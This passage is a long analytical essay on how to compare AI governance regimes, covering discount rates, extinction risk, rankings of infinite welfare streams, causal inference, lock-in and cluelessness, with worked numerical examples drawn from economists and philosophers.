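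In his 2007 review of the economics of climate change, Nicholas Stern used a δ of 0.1%, an η of 1 and growth of 1.3%, which give a discount rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus used a δ of 1%, an η of 2 and growth of 2%, which give a rate of 5%. Damage a century away keeps about a quarter of its weight at Stern's rate and less than 1% at Nordhaus's. In *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves attributes almost all of their disagreement about how much to do immediately to this difference in rates.

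A choice between AI regimes doesn't fit the formula well, because the regime affects g. With Growiec and Prettner's figures, including a δ of 3% and an η of 1.5, r is 5.6% if AI doesn't take over and 48% if it does and growth reaches 30%. The derivation also assumes a small sacrifice on a path that otherwise stays the same. Greaves explains that for very large changes one has to calculate the total value of each path directly. The utility function then already allows for the falling value of extra consumption, so δ is the only discount rate left to choose. Anyone who discounts welfare scores, such as the 80 and 30 for later lives under slow and fast, should also use δ, because using r would count people's wealth twice.

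### Extinction risk as a discount rate

Stern set δ at 0.1% to allow for a yearly risk that something other than climate change wipes out humanity. If that risk is a constant h, humanity survives for t years with probability e^(−ht), and multiplying welfare in year t by this probability is equivalent to discounting it at rate h. *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* (2013) describes a view, going back to Ramsey, that little besides the risk of extinction could justify discounting later welfare.

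But h describes how likely later people are to exist, not how much their welfare matters. It belongs with the probabilities in a regime's prospect, and it may differ between regimes. Suppose that welfare is the same every year for as long as humanity survives, and that extinction risk is 0.2% a year under one regime and 0.1% under another. Without pure time preference, the expected total is proportional to 1/h, or 500 years against 1,000, so the safer regime is twice as good. With a pure time preference (δ) of 1% a year, the total is proportional to 1/(δ + h), or 83 against 91, so the safer regime is only 9% better.

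Using Stern's 0.1% discount rate for both regimes would assume that they carry the same risk of extinction. Someone who lists extinction as a possible future, as in the invented case, and also discounts for it counts that risk twice.

### Should later welfare count for less?

Ramsey thought that δ should be zero and that favouring earlier generations arises "merely from the weakness of the imagination" (quoted in Zame 2007, *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*). The philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already written that "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". If δ were 1% a year, one death today would count as much as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now, and it is hard to see how the date could justify that.

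Discounting can also favour a future that is worse for someone and better for nobody. Greaves describes a case, based on an argument by Tyler Cowen, in which Sarah could live in this century or the next. Suppose her lifetime welfare would be 50 if she lived now and 51 if she lived a hundred years later, and nobody else is affected. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the 51 counts as about 19, so discounting favours her living now, although she would be worse off. Cases like this are rare, but a frozen embryo can already be implanted years after its creation.

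If we applied the same yearly discount to the past as well as the future, a death would count for more the earlier it happened. If we discount only the future, we can expect to regret our choices. In Greaves's example, Ben gives each future day's pleasure 60% less weight than the day before's. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday. By Wednesday neither day is in the future, so he counts them equally and, as he could have predicted on Monday, wishes he had chosen the two.

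The best-known objection to a zero rate is that it asks too much of people alive now. Take a simple economy in which all growth comes from saving and every investment earns a return of R. If people save a share s of their income, growth is sR. The best amount to save makes R equal to δ + ηg, so

s = (R − δ)/(ηR).

When δ is zero, the share of income people should save, s, is 1/η, whatever the return. With an η of 1.5, they should save two thirds of their income, and the economist Kenneth Arrow calculated a similar figure. They would be making this sacrifice for people much richer than themselves. With the same η, a return of 5% and a δ of 3%, the share falls to 27%.

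But raising η to 3 while leaving δ at zero also lowers the share saved, to a third, and technical progress that requires no saving would lower it further. So someone who finds two thirds excessive needn't conclude that later welfare matters less. And in some of Bostrom's examples, discounting makes the best delay longer rather than shorter.

Arrow also argued that people may favour their own generation, just as they may favour their own children. Cowen and Parfit replied that later welfare can be equally valuable even if nobody has a duty to maximise total value. A discount rate is a strange way to represent special ties. I may owe more to my grandchildren than to people born in 3000, but I have no closer tie to them than to people born in 3100. A discount rate of 1% a year would still count the welfare of those born in 3000 2.7 times as much.

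Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, surveyed researchers who had published on discounting in leading economics journals, and 185 gave figures. The most common answer for pure time preference (δ) was zero, but the median was 0.5%, the mean was 1.1% and the highest was 8%. More than three quarters would accept an overall discount rate on goods of 2%, but people who accept the same overall rate can weigh distant welfare very differently. One economist might reach 2% with a δ of zero and an ηg of 2%, while another might have a δ of 2% and expect no growth. The first gives full weight to welfare a thousand years from now, while the second gives it less than three billionths of full weight.

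A separate question is whether experts should choose the discount rate at all. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out that researchers choose it now, although they could ask the public. The economist Arthur Pigou called government a trustee for the unborn, but Stephen Marglin thought a democratic government should reflect only the preferences of its present citizens. On his view, a government could discount later welfare because its citizens do, even if that welfare is no less valuable.

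### Uncertainty about the rate

The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that someone unsure which rate is right should discount the distant future at close to the lowest rate they consider possible. The method is to average the weights that the possible rates produce, then find the single rate that gives the same average. If 1% and 3% are equally likely, this *certainty-equivalent* rate falls with time:

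| Years from now | Weight at 1% | Weight at 3% | Average weight | Certainty-equivalent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 23% | 42% | 1.8% |
| 200 | 14% | 0.3% | 7% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | almost 0 | 0.002% | 1.1% |

After 200 years, the 3% rate gives welfare so little weight that nearly all of the average weight comes from the 1% rate. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) follows a US Environmental Protection Agency method in which the certainty-equivalent rate also declines, in this case because future growth is uncertain.

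The result assumes that one of the two rates holds throughout. If a new rate were drawn at random each year, the certainty-equivalent rate would stay near 2%. The result also assumes that we should average the weights on future benefits. Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that one could instead average what a present investment would grow to. One dollar becomes about $7 after 200 years at 1% and $369 at 3%, an average of $188, which corresponds to a rate of 2.7%. This rate rises towards 3% as the period lengthens. Greaves reports wide agreement that something like Weitzman's conclusion is right, but no such agreement on why or under exactly what conditions.

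The case for averaging is much simpler when the uncertainty is about extinction risk. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, and humanity survives for 200 years, the probability that it is 1% rises to about 98%. *Why wait?* (2026) derives a declining discount rate from uncertain hazards in the same way.

Averaging is harder to defend when people disagree about ethics. In 2001, Weitzman applied his method to the opinions of 2,160 economists and treated their answers as evidence about a single correct discount rate. *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) notes that the spread in their answers could instead reflect differences in taste. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) argues against using any single rate to cover both factual and ethical uncertainty.

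A declining rate can also lead later generations to break earlier plans. People today would discount welfare in 2300 relative to welfare in 2200 at not much more than 1% a year. If people in 2200 applied the same schedule from their own date, they would start at about 2% and might abandon a project meant to benefit people in 2300.

If it is right to average the weights that different discount rates give to future welfare, even a small probability that the correct rate is zero has large consequences. With a 5% chance of a zero rate, the average weight never falls below 5%, however distant the welfare. This matters only if the choice of regime still makes a difference that far ahead. But if the future never ends and total welfare is infinite, the total remains infinite even when weighted at 5%.

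### Futures without an end

Suppose humanity never dies out, and each generation's welfare is 80 under slow and 30 under fast. Without discounting, both totals are infinite, even though every generation does better under slow. Economists have therefore looked for ways to rank endless streams of welfare without adding them up. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) explains that they usually want such a ranking to satisfy two conditions. *Anonymity* means that swapping the welfare levels of any two generations leaves a stream equally good. The *Pareto* condition, in its strong form, means that raising some generation's welfare without lowering any other's makes a stream better.

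Anonymity has to be limited to a finite number of swaps. Compare the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … with 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which differs only in the second generation. Both contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so an infinite reshuffle could turn one into the other. If such reshuffles made no difference, the streams would be equally good, but the second is better by Pareto.

Even with finite swaps, a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies both conditions has serious drawbacks, which Zame summarises. Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that it can't be continuous, meaning that in some cases one stream is worse than another, yet arbitrarily small changes to each generation's welfare would make it at least as good. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that no assignment of numbers to streams can represent such a ranking, so a common measure for endless futures can't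 be a numerical scale if it treats generations equally and counts every improvement.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson had proved in 1980 that such rankings nevertheless exist. He began with the pairs of streams that the two conditions already rank, where reordering finitely many generations in one stream makes it at least as good as the other for every generation and better for at least one. He ranked the remaining pairs using the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that allows infinitely many choices without a rule for making them.

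Zame proved that no explicit definition can replace this step. Nobody can write down a ranking and prove from the standard axioms of mathematics that it is complete and transitive and satisfies both conditions. Luc Lauwers independently reached a similar result using different methods. A government could therefore know that a suitable ranking exists and still have no way to find out which regime that ranking places highest.

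Zame also claimed that any ranking satisfying anonymity must leave almost all pairs of streams either equal or unranked. In a correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen refuted this with a ranking that puts one stream strictly above the other in almost every pair. Their ranking also depends on the axiom of choice, and the results about explicit definitions still hold.

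Weakening the Pareto condition is of limited help. Suppose that each generation's welfare is either 0 or 1, and that one stream of welfare must rank above another only when every generation is better off in it. Zame gives a ranking that meets this condition: the stream of all ones is best, and all others are equally good. Under this ranking, a future in which every generation but one has welfare 1 is no better than a future in which every generation has welfare 0.

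### Comparing two streams

A more practical approach is to accept an incomplete ranking. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) credits Carl Christian von Weizsäcker with introducing the *overtaking* criterion in 1965. Under this criterion, one welfare stream is better than another if, from some generation onwards, its running total stays ahead by at least some fixed amount.

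Suppose that slow gives the first two generations less but all later ones more:

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8, … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Fast | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Slow's running lead | −2 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Slow moves ahead at the seventh generation and stays ahead, so it is better. If generations are 25 years apart, a pure time preference above about 0.8% a year would reverse the ranking. Slow is therefore better at the median rate in the survey by Drupp and colleagues, but fast is better at the mean rate.

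Now suppose that slow gives every generation 5, while civilisation under fast keeps rising and falling:

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6, … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fast | 6 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Slow's running lead | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The lead keeps switching between fast and slow forever, so the overtaking criterion doesn't rank them. The economist Partha Dasgupta has suggested that anyone troubled by infinite totals could adopt an extremely small positive discount rate. In this example, fast comes out ahead at any positive rate. But if the stream under fast began with 4 and then alternated between 7 and 3, slow would come out ahead at any positive rate. The ranking under a tiny rate therefore depends only on which part of the cycle comes first.

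### If the future is finite

Greaves discusses the reply that we needn't base our ethics on paradoxes about infinity, because humanity will eventually die out, perhaps in the heat death of the universe. If every possible future ends, we can add up the welfare in each one without discounting. The total gives each future a number, weights generations equally and rises with every improvement.

That requires more than believing the future is probably finite. If each regime has even a one-in-a-million chance of an endless future with steady positive welfare, expected total welfare is infinite under both.

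Expected total welfare can be infinite even when extinction is certain to come eventually. Suppose that the yearly risk of extinction is constant but unknown, and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1%. The risk might be very low, which allows futures so long that the expected number of years is infinite. It becomes finite if the universe stops supporting life at some date. If that date is a billion years away, humanity's expected future is about 1,700 years, and if it is 10¹⁰⁰ years away, about 23,000. The undiscounted value of the future would then depend heavily on that date.

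## Can we know what would have happened under another regime?

In the invented case, the assumed probability of extinction is 0.10 under the slow regime and 0.30 under the fast one. To estimate these probabilities for real regimes, we would have to know what would happen under each, but the world will follow only one.

Statisticians state this problem in terms of *potential outcomes*. Let Y(1) be how well things would go if the world halted AI development, and Y(0) how well they would go if it didn't. The effect of the halt is Y(1) − Y(0), but nobody can observe both outcomes. Doctors face the same problem with each patient in a drug trial, but they have many patients. If they assign the drug at random, the treated and untreated groups differ only by chance apart from the drug, so the difference between the groups' average outcomes is a good estimate of the drug's average effect.

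A worldwide regime applies to everyone, which leaves no control group. Comparing countries is of limited help, because the comparison requires that one country's regime not affect another's outcomes. For example, a Canadian ban on advanced AI wouldn't protect Canadians if a system built in the United States killed everyone.

Even with many cases, a simple comparison can mislead if nobody assigns the treatment at random. Let D be 1 for cases that adopt a policy and 0 for the others, and let E stand for an average. Then

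E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y | D = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1] + (E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0]).

The left side is the difference we observe. The right side splits it into the policy's effect on those who adopted it and the difference that would have existed anyway, which is called *selection bias*.

### Democracy and growth

Research on democracy shows how much we can learn when there are many cases. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. GDP per person averaged $8,149 in democracies and $2,074 in nondemocracies, but rich and poor countries differ in many other ways. Countries also tend to become democratic after their economies shrink, so in a simple before-and-after comparison, recovery from a crisis could look like an effect of democracy.

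Their main model explains each country's GDP per person in a given year, measured in logarithms, by whether it is a democracy, its GDP in the previous four years, everything about the country that stays constant, and whatever affects all countries that year. The four earlier years are there to account for the crisis. In this model, democracy adds about 0.79% to GDP per person at first, and gains carry over from year to year because GDP depends on its own past. If β is the first gain and the γs are the weights on the four earlier years, the gain eventually reaches

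β/(1 − (γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + γ₄)) = 0.787%/(1 − 0.963),

or about 21%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 7% to 35%.

Reading the result as causal requires assuming that countries that democratise would otherwise have grown like others with similar recent GDP and long-run development. Acemoglu and colleagues call this assumption strong but not implausible. They also made an estimate using regional waves of democratisation, in which neighbouring countries with similar political histories changed together. This method filters out reasons for change peculiar to one country, and it gave a gain of about 25% over 25 years.

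It is hard to imagine much better evidence about political systems than this, yet its estimate of an effect on income over a few decades still has a wide interval. It draws on 122 transitions to democracy and 71 away from it, but there have been no transitions to a worldwide halt on advanced AI or to a government monopoly over it.

The reasons democracy helped growth might not carry over either. Acemoglu and colleagues found signs that democracy raises growth partly through schooling, health care and investment, all of which matter in an economy that depends on human workers. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill warns that even democracies could become autocratic once nobody needs human labour for production or war. If so, evidence from 1960 to 2010 may reflect a relationship between governments and citizens that AI would end.

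We also cannot learn from the historical record how often a kind of regime leads to human extinction, because humanity survived in every history that anyone can study.

### Effects that last for centuries

Other research seems to offer evidence about much longer periods. For example, economists have reported that the slave trade still holds back African development, and that places that had medieval pogroms later supported the Nazis more. These findings often look extremely unlikely to be due to chance.

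Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, argue that this appearance can be misleading because neighbouring places resemble one another. A thousand towns in two regions may provide little more information than the two regions do. Conley and Kelly scattered 250 imaginary towns over a map and gave each a "historical" value and a "modern" value. Both sets of values varied smoothly across the map, but they were unrelated to each other. A standard test should have found a significant relationship in about 5% of simulations, but it found one in 38%.

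They then re-examined one leading result from each of 30 published studies, allowing for broad geographical trends and for similarity between neighbours. Only two results remained significant at the 5% level, and another two at the 10% level. In two thirds of the studies, the relationship was reversed in at least one large region. Kelly's earlier paper, *Understanding Persistence*, found that simple checks for geographical trends typically cut the estimated effects by more than half.

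Conley and Kelly think the data can't show whether history's lasting effects are large or trivial. This undermines both the claim that institutions shape societies for centuries and the claim that their effects reliably fade.

### How long a difference lasts

A regime can last for a very long time without making a lasting difference. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, separate the two. Suppose that some event brings about or prolongs a feature of the world, such as an international agreement. Let T be how long the feature lasts given the event, and let ΔT and ΔV be the amounts of time and value that the event adds. They define

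- *significance* as ΔV/ΔT, the value added per extra year;
- *persistence* as T;
- *contingency* as ΔT/T, the share of the feature's duration that is due to the event.

Multiplying significance, persistence and contingency gives ΔV. Suppose a campaign leads to a treaty on AI that lasts 300 years and is worth 5 units a year. Without the campaign, countries would have signed the same treaty 30 years later, and it would have ended on the same date. Significance is 5, persistence is 300 and contingency is 0.1 (30 of the 300 years), so the campaign adds 150 units of value rather than 1,500.

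When persistence and contingency are uncertain, multiplying their averages can overestimate the campaign's effect. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In one, the treaty lasts ten years and would never have existed without the campaign. In the other, it lasts 1,000 years and would have existed anyway. Average persistence is 505 years and average contingency is 0.5, so their product is about 250 years. But the campaign adds ten years in the first case and none in the second, an average of five. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this mistake by averaging the durations before dividing one by the other. The example may be realistic, since the most durable institutions could also be the ones that many different histories would have produced.

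The framework works best when an event makes something last longer. A regime that made an institution fairer without changing how long it lasts would have a ΔT of zero, so its significance would be undefined. For such cases, an alternative version defines contingency as the share of the feature's value, rather than of its duration, that depends on the event.

### Fading or lock-in

The difference between two AI regimes may not last. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney models the possibility that later events wipe out the effects of what we do now. For instance, a treaty might prevent one catastrophe, only for another to destroy humanity a few centuries later.

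If such an event has a constant rate r, it works like the constant extinction risk in the last section. In a simplified model where the difference is worth v each year, the expected total value of the difference is v/r, which is 100 years' worth if r is 1% a year.

Tarsney also considers a future in which humanity settles other star systems. The volume it occupies, and so the value at stake each year, could then grow with the cube of time. If the yearly value is kt³, the expected total is 6k/r⁴, so cutting r to a tenth makes the total 10,000 times as large. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, Tarsney keeps r constant partly for simplicity and partly because he wants assumptions unfavourable to longtermism, the view that the far future matters most in deciding what to do now. A civilisation spread over many stars would presumably be harder to knock off course, so r might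 fall.

Tarsney finds that the case for trying to influence the far future mostly survives in his model, but may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. For example, suppose r is almost certainly 1% a year, with one chance in a thousand that it is only 0.001%. Because of the fourth power in the cubic version, the unlikely rate contributes about a billion times as much to the expected total as the likely one.

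MacAskill thinks AI might bring the rate close to zero by making some commitments binding indefinitely. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made much of the technical case in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). Human institutions drift because their members die, forget and change their minds. AI systems could keep an exact record of an institution's goals, correct copying errors and enforce those goals for millions of years. *Beyond Existential Risk* extends the argument to the distribution of resources, which could also become fixed this century.

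Even a small chance of lock-in would account for most of the expected total. Suppose the difference between two regimes has a 1% chance of lasting a million years and otherwise fades at 1% a year. The case where it fades contributes 99 years' worth of value to the expected total, and lock-in contributes 10,000.

To find out who is right, researchers could test whether AI systems keep the same goals through many rounds of copying and retraining, and whether rules enforced by AI withstand insiders who try to change them. It would also matter whether one power could permanently keep out rivals, since even an institution whose goals never change can lose a war. Researchers could also check whether old constitutions and religions are less likely to collapse in a given year than young ones. If they are, assuming a constant rate of collapse is wrong even without AI.

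If an institution said to be locked in broke down, that would be strong evidence against the claim, but its survival would be only weak evidence for the claim until a long time had passed. An institution with a 0.1% chance of failing each year would have a 95% chance of lasting 50 years, so observing it for that long would barely help us distinguish it from one that could never fail.

Lasting effects must also be predictable to help us choose between regimes. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* grants that MacAskill makes a surprisingly strong case for persistence, but objects that he gives no evidence that we can predictably raise the future's expected value. If a regime were as likely to lock in good values as equally bad ones, its persistence would raise the stakes but give us no reason to choose or reject it.

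Because we don't know which commitments are right, MacAskill suggests, among other things, making new ones explicitly temporary, so that a law or institution ends unless people renew it. In effect, this deliberately reintroduces fading. His example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. It began under interim agreements, and negotiations on permanent ones started after five years.

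### Which worlds a regime saves

Trammell (2018) pointed out in *Which World Gets Saved* that the worlds that need saving may be different from those that would survive anyway. In the S × F model, we may therefore misjudge the benefit of a safer regime if we raise the chance of survival, S, but hold the value of the surviving future, F, fixed.

Forethought's calculation in its *Supplement* (2025) illustrates this with two equally likely kinds of world.

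| | Well-run world | Badly run world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of existential catastrophe | 2% | 38% | 20% |
| Value of the future if civilisation survives | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Suppose we learn that a catastrophe would have happened if a new regime hadn't prevented it. The probability that we live in a badly run world is then

0.38/(0.38 + 0.02) = 0.95.

The expected value of the future we have saved is (0.95 × 0.01) + (0.05 × 0.19) = 0.019, instead of 0.10. Preventing the catastrophe is still good, but only about a fifth as good as it seemed.

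We can check this without assuming that we learn anything. With the present risks, a well-run world has an expected value of 0.98 × 0.19, or about 0.186, and a badly run one has 0.62 × 0.01, or about 0.006, for an average of 0.0962. Removing all the risk would raise the average to 0.10, a gain of 0.0038. Multiplying the 20-point increase in the chance of survival by the average value of 0.10 would give a gain of 0.02, more than five times the correct figure.

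The effect depends on what a regime protects against. In Trammell's example, asteroids would hit peaceful and violent civilisations equally often, while preventing nuclear war disproportionately saves violent ones. In the table, a regime that cut the risk by one percentage point in both kinds of world would save futures worth 0.10 on average. Similarly, an AI regime that prevented technical accidents might save fairly typical worlds, while one that restrained reckless competition might mostly save worlds that are bad at cooperating. Equal reductions in the probability of extinction could then have very different values.

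Whether "badly run" is a fixed fact about a world matters just as much. If a regime could turn every badly run world into a well-run one, the average would rise from 0.0962 to about 0.186, almost 24 times the gain from removing all the risk. An international halt might somewhat reduce the risk and also improve how the world is run, since countries that had learned to cooperate over AI might govern other things better too. A commenter on Trammell's essay similarly objected that people's behaviour depends heavily on their situation. If so, someone's attempt to start a nuclear war would be weak evidence about how people will behave in the long run.

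Saved worlds could even be better than average. Forethought's example is uncertainty about how much an ideal program could do with a given amount of computing power. If it could do a great deal, AI could advance quickly and be more likely to take over, but the same computing power could also create more value in a good future. Forethought thinks the argument for worse worlds is stronger on balance, but acknowledges that this is debatable.

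### Comparing scenarios

Without a control group, one way to compare regimes is to imagine different circumstances and ask which regime would do best in each. The regimes could be, for example, a global moratorium, a race by one country or alliance for strategic advantage, and cooperative development, in which governments regulate AI and work together while companies continue to build it.

Two uncertainties seem particularly important: how hard it is to give advanced AI the right goals and how soon it will arrive. If the task is easy and advanced AI is decades away, cooperative development looks attractive because ordinary regulation has time to work. If the task is easy but advanced AI is a few years away, the case for strategic advantage is stronger. If the task is very hard and time is short, a moratorium looks best because it would hardly matter who won the race.

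Such a comparison holds the circumstances fixed and changes the strategy, as an experiment would, which is an advantage over looking at how countries with each strategy have fared. But someone must judge how each strategy would turn out in each scenario, and people may judge differently. If no strategy is best in every scenario, choosing one also requires estimating how likely each scenario is and how much better one strategy would be than another.

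Holding the arrival date of advanced AI fixed is also a problem, because a race brings that date forward and a moratorium delays it. Someone who asks how a moratorium would perform if advanced AI arrives within five years may therefore be asking about a moratorium that failed. It would be better to hold fixed how soon advanced AI would arrive under present policies, and then let each strategy speed it up or slow it down.

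The grid also treats every strategy as available, but a government acting alone can only seek a global moratorium. The attempt might end in a weaker treaty, or in no treaty and greater mistrust, so the prospect should include those outcomes too.

### Why a conditional forecast is not an effect

Another approach is to ask forecasters for two probabilities, one of extinction if governments adopt a halt and one if they don't. A *decision market* does this by having traders bet on an outcome under each policy. The government picks the policy whose price implies the better outcome, and bets on the other policy are cancelled.

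Both methods can go wrong even if every forecast is accurate. Suppose that advanced AI is equally likely to be dangerous or mild, that a halt halves the risk of extinction in either case, and that governments are much more likely to agree on a halt if they see signs of danger.

| | Dangerous | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without a halt | 40% | 4% |
| Risk with a halt | 20% | 2% |
| Chance that governments adopt a halt | 90% | 10% |

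If we learn only that governments have adopted a halt, there is a 90% chance that AI is dangerous, so the risk is (0.9 × 20%) + (0.1 × 2%) = 18.2%. If we learn that they haven't, the risk is (0.1 × 40%) + (0.9 × 4%) = 7.6%. Comparing these conditional forecasts makes the halt appear to more than double the risk, although it halves the risk whether AI is dangerous or not. A forecast of the halt's effect instead compares the average risk if governments adopted it regardless of danger, 11%, with the average risk if they never did, 22%.

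The formula at the start of this section explains the reversal. The halt lowers the risk from 36.4% to 18.2% in worlds that adopt it, a drop of 18.2 percentage points. But without the halt, those worlds would have been 28.8 points riskier than the worlds that don't adopt it. The difference between the conditional forecasts is therefore −18.2 + 28.8 = 10.6 points. Economic crises before democratisation can distort comparisons in the same way, because countries often change how they are governed when conditions are bad.

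The bias can also run in the other direction. If only well-run worlds manage to agree on a halt, a low risk after a halt may mostly reflect how well run those worlds are. Trammell raises the related question of whether people who work to reduce extinction risk should treat their own choice as evidence that the future will be good. They should count this evidence under evidential decision theory and leave it out under causal decision theory. To know what a halt would change, we need the causal comparison.

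Better information would narrow the gap. If forecasters in the example knew that AI was dangerous, they would put the risk at 20% with a halt and 40% without, which is the right comparison. In practice, governments may have secret information or act on motives that forecasters can only guess at. One could instead ask forecasters to imagine that a coin toss had decided whether to halt. This is the right question, but if no coin is ever tossed, nobody can check the answers directly.

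A decision market could solve this problem if the government sometimes chose the policy by lottery and the market cancelled all bets the rest of the time. Its prices would then reflect the policy's effect rather than the reasons for adopting it. This could work for choices that a government makes often and where mistakes do little lasting harm, such as how to inspect data centres, but probably no government would decide by lottery whether to halt AI.

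Distant outcomes are also hard to bet on. Nobody could collect on a correct bet that humanity would die out, and few traders would wait centuries to learn whether a regime had made people better off. A market would have to use an earlier outcome, such as the number of serious AI accidents in the next five years. Forecasters can build a track record on such questions, but that record can't show whether fewer accidents in those five years lead to a better future a thousand years later.

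## What if the most important consequences cannot be foreseen?

A choice between regimes may also have effects that nobody has thought of. If those effects could make either regime far better than the other, we may have no sufficient reason to think that one regime's total consequences are better than the other's, a situation philosophers call *cluelessness*.

### Effects that cancel out

James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) argues that unforeseeable effects are a problem for consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. Lenman imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany who, around 100 BC, spares a pregnant woman. She is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. The bandit couldn't have known this, and Lenman argues that we are in much the same position. Ordinary acts change who will be born, as Parfit's energy policies do, so the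 effects we can foresee may be a tiny part of the total.

Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that this kind of ignorance needn't affect our choices. Sparing the woman might lead to a tyrant, but so might killing her, and nothing the bandit knows makes one more likely than the other. Suppose that a remote effect e has value v(e), and that we have exactly as much reason to expect it from act A as from act B. It then contributes

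v(e) × (P(e | A) − P(e | B)) = 0

to the difference in expected value. Adding up any finite number of such effects still gives zero, so the foreseeable effects decide the matter. One of the two acts will almost certainly turn out much better than the other. The argument requires only that our evidence be symmetrical between them. Greaves called this *simple cluelessness*.

We face *complex cluelessness* when we have some reasons to think that A's remote effects will be better, different reasons to think that B's will be, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes mosquito nets. Saving children's lives also changes the size of later populations, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad.

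A halt to AI development is a similar case. It would give safety researchers more time, but Bostrom warns that it might also push the work into military programmes. Swapping the bandit's two options leaves his evidence unchanged, but swapping the halt and the race doesn't turn the argument about safety research into the argument about military programmes. We therefore have no reason to set the two probabilities equal, so the remote effects stay in the calculation.

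In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argued that once we count indirect effects, we may be unable to say that giving to an effective malaria charity is better than giving to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. The title refers to *maximality*, a decision rule that rules out an option only if some alternative has a higher expected value under every probability assignment that the evidence allows.

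### Probabilities without exact numbers

That rule applies to *imprecise probabilities*, which represent a person's beliefs with a set of probability assignments instead of one. Someone might say that the evidence is consistent with any risk of extinction from 10% to 60%, rather than settle on 30%. Each number in the range gives a regime a different expected value. Averaging those expected values would require a weight for each number, and on this view the evidence doesn't settle the weights either.

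Incomparable options differ from tied ones because a small enough improvement to one leaves them incomparable, whereas any improvement would break a tie. DiGiovanni, the main defender of the argument below, gives the example of an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which had nearly 34,000 signatures. Suppose you have weighed everything, including the letter, and still can't say whether a pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe. He thinks you needn't start favouring the pause if the letter reaches 40,000 signatures.

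Michael Dickens, who entered a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, doesn't share this intuition. If the letter gained more signatures than he expected, his estimate would move a little. He thinks that someone who goes back and forth over a pause has a single estimate that keeps changing as they think, rather than a permanent range. If so, they should act on the estimate they have when they stop thinking.

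### The argument from unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni argues that impartial altruism, which counts everyone's welfare equally wherever and whenever they live, can't justify preferring any action open to us over another. He presented the argument in a series of essays in 2025 and broke it into three premises in *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026). First, an impartial preference for one action is justified only if we expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give that action the higher expected value. Second, we can't form this expectation if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse. Third, our understanding is too coarse for any two actions open to us.

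The third premise rests on *unawareness*. Someone uncertain about how a die will land can still list its six faces, but nobody can list all the futures that AI might bring. The description "misaligned AI takes over" covers futures in which the AI fills space with suffering and others in which it builds a flourishing society of its own. Other futures fit no description anyone has thought of, and DiGiovanni puts these into a catch-all category.

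To handle this, he first lists the broad kinds of future, including the catch-all. He then considers the different ways of filling in the details of each, and the different weights one could defend for them. Each complete set of choices gives an action one expected value, so all the defensible sets together give a range. One action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every defensible set. If it has the higher value under some sets and the lower value under others, the two actions are incomparable.

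DiGiovanni applies this to work on AI control, which tries to keep AI systems from causing harm even if their goals are bad. He calls his inputs wild guesses. In one version, the work has these effects:

| Kind of future | Change in probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over | −2 points | 0.7 |
| Benevolent people shape the future | +1 point | 2 |
| Malevolent people shape the future | +0.1 points | −0.2 |
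| Anything else | +0.9 points | 0 |

Multiplying each change by the value beside it and adding the results gives a gain of 0.0058. But if the benevolent future is worth 0.2 instead of 2, the work causes a loss of 0.0122. The result is negative if that future is worth less than about 1.4.

Rating any benevolent human future below a takeover by misaligned AI may seem absurd, but ruling that out wouldn't settle whether the work's value is positive or negative. If both futures were worth 0.7, the work's value would still be -0.0072, because almost half of the probability taken from AI takeover goes to other futures worth nothing. The result therefore depends heavily on the value of "anything else", the category we understand least.

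We also can't assume that the possibilities we know about are a fair sample, since people may notice the ones they find interesting or that their friends discuss. Past mistakes are another reason for doubt. Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, imagine people in the Middle Ages trying to improve the distant future. They might have spread Christianity by force and never have thought of promoting science. DiGiovanni adds that early warnings about advanced AI seemed clearly useful, but may have helped inspire the founding of companies that now race to build it.

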